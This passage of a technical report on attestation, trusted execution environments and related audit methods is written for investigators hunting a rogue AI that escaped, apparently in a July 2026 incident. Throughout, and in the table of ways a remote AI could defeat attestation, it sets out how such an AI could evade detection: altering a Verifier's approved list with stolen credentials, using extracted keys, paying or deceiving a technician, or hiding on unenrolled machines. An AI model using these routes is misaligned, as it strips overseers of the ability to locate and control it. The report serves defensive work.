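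Confidential computing can also hinder investigators. If a rogue AI rents a confidential virtual machine, the cloud provider can't usefully capture the machine's memory from outside, because the capture will contain only encrypted data. The provider would still have the machine's billing records and network traffic counts.

### Attestation for AI chips

Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware, so a Verifier needs an attestation from each GPU as well as from the main processor. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attested parts a composite device, in which a lead Attester collects the evidence from the other Attesters.

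Cloud customers can already rent GPUs that support hardware attestation. NVIDIA's H100 shipped with a confidential mode in 2023, and Google announced a cloud service using it in May 2025, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

These attestations can establish that a GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, but they provide little information about what it is doing. A GPU running stolen weights could pass them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and that an administrator of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's activity counters.

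*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes data centres whose hardware keeps verifiable records of most or all of their activities. Investigators could use these records to check claims about a particular incident, such as a model's attempt to game its training or a safety test. The July 2026 investigators could have used such records to check the transcripts, but the hardware is still a proposal.

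### When a correct attestation misleads

An agent can take over software after the machine has measured it. Suppose a server starts with approved software on Monday, and on Wednesday an agent exploits a flaw to take control of the running kernel. On Thursday the Verifier sends a new nonce and receives a valid attestation that matches the expected measurements. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the attestation on Thursday, but the measurements were taken on Monday.

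Responders can restart the server and request another attestation. Restarting removes an intruder that exists only in memory, but it also erases the memory, so responders should capture the memory first. They can also keep checking the system while it runs. Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) describes a system in which, each time a program calls the kernel, part of the kernel checks that certain relations between data in memory still hold. An intruder can avoid detection by leaving those relations intact, and checking more of them produces more false alarms.

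Approved software can also have unknown flaws. For example, OpenAI's rebuilt package server could have been running exactly the software OpenAI intended when agents got through it to the internet on 8 July 2026. In that case, its attestation would have been correct and given no warning.

An agent might instead obtain a password for the Verifier and add the altered kernel's measurement to the approved list, so that the server passes attestation. This may be the easiest option for a remote AI, because it requires no hardware flaw and the July agents were good at finding credentials. The Verifier therefore needs separate administrators, for the same reasons that an outside log store does.

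Monfared and colleagues list several software-only attacks that defeat Intel's and AMD's TEEs. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. Manufacturers usually patch such flaws once researchers report them, so an AI would need to find an unpatched machine or a new flaw.

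### Stealing a key from the memory connection

Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign false attestations. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) that can expose these keys. All three use an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and the rest of the computer.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Reported cost |
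|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads encrypted data | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory access so that the attacker can read and write protected data | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads encrypted data | Under $1,000 |

WireTap and TEE.fail work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used these repetitions to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation, on a machine that had the latest security status and counted as fully trusted.

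With that key, the researchers could sign false reports on any processor. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running programs with no TEE protection. A Verifier that receives a valid processor report and a valid GPU report therefore can't assume that both came from the same machine.

These attacks are cheaper and quicker than earlier work suggested. Chuang and colleagues cite a previous estimate of $170,000 for the equipment but built theirs from second-hand parts. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap takes under 45 minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attack needs only limited access to a server's motherboard.

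Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel says its memory encryption isn't meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind, although an integrity mode on some newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD rules out mitigations for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the encryption with a microcode update, so existing processors will probably remain vulnerable.

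For a developer worried about a rogue AI in its own guarded data centre, stolen credentials are a more likely problem than an interposer. Physical attacks matter more when the developer has to prove something to a regulator, because its own staff can open the servers.

### What a remote AI could do alone

| Way to defeat attestation | Possible without a human helper? |
|---|---|
| Take over software after its measurement | Yes, with a flaw in the running software |
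| Exploit approved software | Yes, with a flaw in that software |
| Change the Verifier's approved list | Yes, with access to the Verifier |
| Attack a TEE through software | Yes, on an unpatched machine or with a new flaw |
| Use a key that someone else extracted | Yes, if the AI can obtain the key |
| Extract a key with an interposer | No |

TEE.fail also requires a modified operating system kernel, which an AI with administrator access might be able to install. But a person has to fit the interposer, so the AI could try to pay or deceive a technician. Investigators could then look for a record of the server being switched off and opened.

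The AI wouldn't need its own helper if it could buy or steal a key that someone had already extracted. The WireTap researchers warn that anyone holding such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from processors known to be in secure locations. A key from any other processor would then be useless, though one from an approved processor would still work.

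### Machines outside the scheme

Attestation covers only enrolled machines, meaning those that the Verifier can identify and request evidence from. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, enrols 9,400 and gets a correct result from every one. Its responders have good evidence about the software that started those 9,400 machines, but attestation gives them none about the other 600 or about a server that the AI has rented from another company.

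The flexible-hardware proposal has the same limit. According to its 2025 paper, it can't verify activity in data centres that lack the special hardware. Attestations can lower responders' estimate of the chance that a copy survives on enrolled machines, but they provide no direct evidence about other machines.

Inspectors can look for unenrolled machines in a known data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing the building's power use with what those chips should draw. An unexplained surplus could indicate undeclared chips.

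Power readings are much less useful for finding hidden work on declared chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power record can't rule out if the operator tries to deceive the auditor. From measurements of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, it puts the worst case at 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent.

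In the most restricted case, where the auditor could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that is still 590 GPUs, enough to run 73 copies of a model that needs eight GPUs per copy.

Other power checks try to identify the kind of work a GPU is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites an experiment that used a GPU's electrical current to distinguish training from running a finished model and from non-AI work, with 97 per cent accuracy. This could help auditors find secret training. It would be less useful for finding a surviving copy of a rogue AI, because many of the legitimate GPUs around it would also be running finished models.

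Another approach is to check whether a copy of the AI could have left the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable that carries data in or out and hashing all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

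If the taps were in place before an incident, investigators could learn whether an AI had sent its weights out through those cables. They would need the key to read any encrypted traffic, and the taps wouldn't detect weights that a person carried out of the building on a disk.

### Proving that a device is empty

Responders can get something close to evidence that nothing remains hidden on a single device. Perito and Tsudik proposed a proof of secure erasure, in which a device must fill all its writable memory with random data sent by a verifier and then show that it has stored the data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that holds all of it has no room in that memory for anything else.

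In the simplest version, the device sends all the data back. Perito and Tsudik halved the traffic by having the device return a keyed hash instead. The key is the last part of the random data, so the device can't start computing the hash until everything has arrived. With an ordinary hash, the device could process and discard each piece as it arrived, and keep malicious code in the space this saved.

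In a test of the method on a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest keyed hash took another 28.

To save time, the device can hash only a random sample of its memory. In the paper's example, malicious code occupies 51 of 5,120 blocks and the Verifier samples 512. The paper's formula gives about a 99.4 per cent chance of detection, although the printed figure is 99.94. Sampling is riskier when the target is a rogue AI, because a stolen password might fit in a single block, and a sample of one block in ten would miss it 90 per cent of the time.

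The full proof depends on several assumptions:

- The Verifier knows how much writable memory the device has.
- Nobody has altered the hardware.
- The code that carries out the protocol is in read-only memory.
- The device gets no help from any other machine during the test.

A server in a data centre meets these conditions much less easily than a small sensor does. Its solid-state drives contain more storage than advertised, and its network cards and GPUs have their own writable memory. Any of this storage could hold a password or a small program that the test missed.

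The amount of data is less of an obstacle. A server with 34 terabytes of combined memory and storage could receive that much random data in about 45 minutes over a 100-gigabit connection, if its drives could keep up. Investigators would first have to copy any evidence they needed, because the test overwrites everything on the machine. They would also have to keep the server disconnected until they had cleaned the machines around it, or an agent on one of them could break in again.

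The ban on outside help is hard to enforce, because a device could send the random data to an accomplice, which would store it and calculate the answer. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), a survey of such methods, reports that every software-based protocol up to 2019 assumed that the device and the Verifier were isolated from others. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with the weaker assumption that communication with any accomplice is relatively slow. The device then has to answer before it would have time to consult one.

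Timing works well for detecting help from a distant machine. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so asking a machine 100 kilometres away adds at least a millisecond. Asking one 20 metres away in the same data centre may add only 0.2 microseconds of fibre delay, plus any delay from the network equipment. Responders who suspect neighbouring machines would do better to disconnect the server from every machine except the Verifier.

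Monfared and colleagues apply a related idea to data-centre GPUs. Their test loads a large block of random data into a GPU's memory and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a hash that depends on it. If someone has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for other work, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. For example, reading 80 gigabytes at 3 terabytes a second takes about 0.03 seconds, but fetching it at 60 gigabytes a second takes about 1.3 seconds. The Verifier should be able to detect that difference even over a network.

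They also gave an older GPU a series of computing puzzles while it ran a language model. The puzzles took longer with a small model running than with none, and longer still with a larger one. A Verifier might therefore detect a hidden model by the delay it causes, although the model could keep that delay small by pausing during the puzzle.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use and don't claim they are proof. Their method can distinguish different models of GPU but not two GPUs of the same model, so an identical GPU could run the test in place of the intended one. They consider this acceptable for their purpose, but it would be a serious weakness in a search for a rogue AI, because a large data centre may have thousands of identical GPUs.
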